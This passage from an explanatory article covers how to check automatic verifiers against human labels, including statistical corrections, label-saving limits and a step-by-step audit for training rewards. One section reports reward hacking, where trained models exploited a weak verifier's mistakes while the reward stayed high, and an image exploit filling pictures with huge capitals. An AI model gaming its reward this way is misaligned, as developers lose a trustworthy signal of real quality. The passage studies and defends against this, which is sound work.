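The test is much less useful for judgments of taste. On two sets of preferences between generated images, human agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues recommend at least 0.2, because a model can match people who barely agree without learning anything useful. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1.

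A pass can also hide disagreement between groups. On a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but three of them failed when the researchers tested Latinx raters separately. Neither version of the test can detect a mistake that the model and the raters share.

### Correcting the verifier's pass rate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to estimate an average, such as a generator's pass rate, from many automatic verdicts and a few human ones. The developer runs the verifier on $N$ outputs and has people label another $n$ outputs that the verifier has also scored. The corrected pass rate is

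$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - v_j)$$

Here $v$ is the verifier's verdict and $h$ is the human verdict, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the verifier passes 81% of the large set, and the human pass rate on the small set is 11 percentage points higher than the verifier's, the estimate is 92%.

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is

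$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(h-v)}{n}+\frac{\text{Var}(v)}{N}}$$

When $N$ is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term, so the method helps only if the differences between the verifier's and people's verdicts vary less than people's verdicts do. The table shows two hypothetical verifiers, each with 200 human labels and 10,000 other outputs. People pass 92% of the outputs in both cases, and the error rates are shares of all outputs.

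| | Strict verifier | Accurate verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects | 13% | 2% |
| Wrongly accepts | 2% | 1% |
| Verifier's own pass rate | 81% | 91% |
| Standard error, human labels only | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Standard error, simple correction | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Standard error, tuned correction | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |

The simple correction removes the strict verifier's bias but gives a less certain result than using people's verdicts alone. People accept nearly every output, so their verdicts have a variance of only 0.074. The strict verifier disagrees with them on 15% of outputs, and the difference between its verdicts and theirs has a variance of 0.138.

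*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by mixing the corrected estimate with the plain human average:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\hat\theta + (1-\lambda)\,\bar h$$

The program chooses the weight $\lambda$ from the data, giving more weight to a verifier that closely follows people's verdicts. In the example, the best weight is about 0.29 for the strict verifier and 0.75 for the accurate one. With the best weight, the result is never less certain than the human average, although in practice the developer has to estimate that weight. Adding the strict verifier to the 200 human labels gives as much certainty as about 242 human labels alone, and adding the accurate one gives as much as about 558.

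Both versions assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample from the same source as the unlabelled ones. The developer also can't use those labels to adjust the verifier. Ghosh and colleagues chose GenEval's confidence threshold for counting because it agreed best with annotators, so correcting its counting scores would require new labels.

### Why an old correction may not fit a new generator

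A different correction uses the verifier's accuracy on good and bad outputs separately. If $q_1$ is the share of good outputs it accepts, $q_0$ the share of bad outputs it rejects, and $p$ its overall pass rate, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

For the strict verifier, $q_1$ is 0.859 and $q_0$ is 0.75, so the formula turns the reported 81% into 92%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a developer can measure $q_1$ and $q_0$ once and reuse them for every generator only if the verifier's error rates stay the same, which benchmark drift makes doubtful.

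Suppose people also pass 92% of a newer generator's images, but the verifier now accepts only 80% of the good ones. Its overall pass rate is 75.6%, which the old correction turns into 83%, nine points too low. The formula also becomes unstable when the verifier is barely better than chance, because the denominator is close to zero. Even with a better verifier, 200 labels would include only about 16 bad images from which to estimate $q_0$.

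The correction is needed even when agreement is high. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that agreement of $r$ guarantees the right order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$, which is 14 percentage points at 93% agreement. Developers therefore need human labels for each generator they want to compare.

### How many labels can a verifier save?

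Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit on any such correction. If a judge's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true score, the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, no matter how many outputs it judges.

The proof covers yes/no verdicts from a judge treated as a black box, human labels for a random sample, and corrections that are right on average. For judges that return probabilities, the researchers prove a similar limit only for the tuned correction. More selective sampling might save somewhat more, but in their experiments it rarely beat the factor of two for the strongest models.

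The limit applies to the strict verifier because it agrees with people 85% of the time, which is below the generator's true score of 92%. This verifier saves much less than half of the labels. The accurate verifier agrees with people 97% of the time, so the limit does not apply to it. It makes three mistakes for every eight the generator makes. At that ratio, the general form of the theorem allows 200 labels to be worth up to about 1,070, but they are actually worth 558.

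A narrow check can avoid the limit if judging the output is much easier than producing it. For example, counting the giraffes in a picture may be easier than drawing exactly four. But the limit may apply once the generator improves. It did not apply to GenEval with Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 2023, because GenEval agreed with people 83% of the time, well above the generator's human pass rate of 57%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the gap between GenEval and people was 17.7 points, so they agreed at most 82.3% of the time. That is below the human pass rate of 93.1%, so the limit applies.

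The human labels must also measure the same narrow property as the check. If OCR reads the text on a poster as well as people do, it can replace many of the human labels needed to estimate how often the spelling is right, but far fewer of those needed to estimate how often people like the whole poster.

Agreement alone doesn't show how many human labels a verifier will save. In the example, a program that accepts 92% of images at random would agree with people on 85% of them, the same as the strict verifier. It would save no labels, even though its pass rate would also be correct.

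In experiments with language models, Dorner and colleagues found possible savings above a factor of two only when strong models judged much weaker ones. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' replies, the possible savings with GPT-4 as a judge were always below that factor. The theorem also applies to newer judges, because it depends on how a judge compares with the model it evaluates.

### Why passing these tests does not license training

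The results of all these methods apply to the kind of outputs the developer sampled. But training shifts the model's outputs towards whatever the verifier scores highly, as research on overoptimisation shows.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked this change in language models that answer medical and scientific questions. A verifier decided which criteria each answer met. Every 25 training iterations, three stronger models rejudged the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to credit. The researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

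| Verifier and subject | Agreement before training | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini, science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some new credits would be wrong even without exploitation, because a verifier that makes random mistakes will sometimes credit a criterion it rejected earlier. The rise is stronger evidence that training exploited GPT-4o mini's mistakes. The reward did not reveal the problem, since it was still at or near its peak when training ended. The comparison used models instead of people, so it would miss any mistakes that the verifier and all three models share.

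Better agreement before training doesn't always lead to a better reward, so the 92% agreement in the table may not be safe enough. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a small model to check mathematical answers that fixed rules had rejected. The share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. Yet the language model trained with it averaged 55.6 on mathematics tests, compared with 57.3 for the one trained with the original checker. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuned checkers were more vulnerable to reward hacking.

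A random sample can also miss an exploit while it is still rare. In the "BOOKSELLER" example, only 1% of the pictures were filled with huge capitals before training, so a random sample of 200 would contain about two on average, and 13% of samples would contain none. If the developer looked at the highest-scoring pictures instead, all of them would show the exploit.

### An audit for a training reward

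An audit therefore has to continue throughout training and look closely at the outputs the verifier rewards most. It could use the following procedure, with sample sizes suited to a run of 150 steps.

1. **Write two questions for the raters.** One should match the verifier's task, such as "Is the word spelt correctly?" The other should be whether the picture as a whole is acceptable. The second question reveals faults that the check doesn't cover.
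2. **Test the verifier before training.** Three raters label 100 outputs from the current generator, made from prompts like those that users write. The developer runs the alternative annotator test for each skill, with extra weight on the rarer verdict, and records how well the raters agree with each other. A verifier that fails should not become the reward.
3. **Set the stopping rules in advance.** For example, training stops if the reward rises while the human pass rate falls, or if raters reject more than a fixed share of the highest-scoring outputs.
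4. **Draw fresh samples every 25 steps.** The developer uses prompts kept out of training and takes 200 outputs at random, 50 from those with the highest rewards, and 50 that pass where the previous saved version failed. Raters don't see the rewards. A few images from earlier audits, mixed in unannounced, show whether the raters' own standards have shifted.
5. **Analyse the samples separately.** Only the random sample can provide the human pass rate, with the tuned correction if it helps. The other two are deliberately unrepresentative, and their purpose is to reveal wrong acceptances.
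6. **Compare the finished model with the original.** Raters choose between their outputs on new prompts, without knowing which is which. They also look at several outputs for the same prompt, to catch a loss of variety.
7. **Repeat the audit after any change.** A new generator, a new version of the VLM or a rewritten instruction to it calls for new labels. Huang and colleagues found that fixed rules for checking mathematics missed more correct answers as the models being checked grew stronger, so even a program that hasn't changed needs another test.

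The developer has to include outputs that passed the check in every sample that people review. Reviewing only the failures is unsafe, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) shows for automatic judges of customer-transaction agents. If a judge reports no failures, its reports alone can't set any upper limit on the true failure rate, because it may have missed them.

An audit of this size can detect only fairly large changes. With 200 random labels at each point and a pass rate near 92%, the difference between two saved versions has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a fall of less than about five points could be chance. The tuned correction reduces this error while the verifier is accurate, but helps less if training starts to exploit the verifier. Checking fifty newly passed outputs would usually reveal a rise in wrong acceptances as large as the one from 39% to 65%, but not a rise of a few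 points. Even if 200 accepted outputs contained no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so reviewers could miss the huge capitals before training makes them common.

The six rounds of step 4 need 1,800 labelled images, about 1% of the images the run generates. At the earlier price of 71 cents each, labelling them would cost about \$1,300. Training can continue while people label the images, as long as the developer keeps each saved version of the model to return to if the audit finds a problem.
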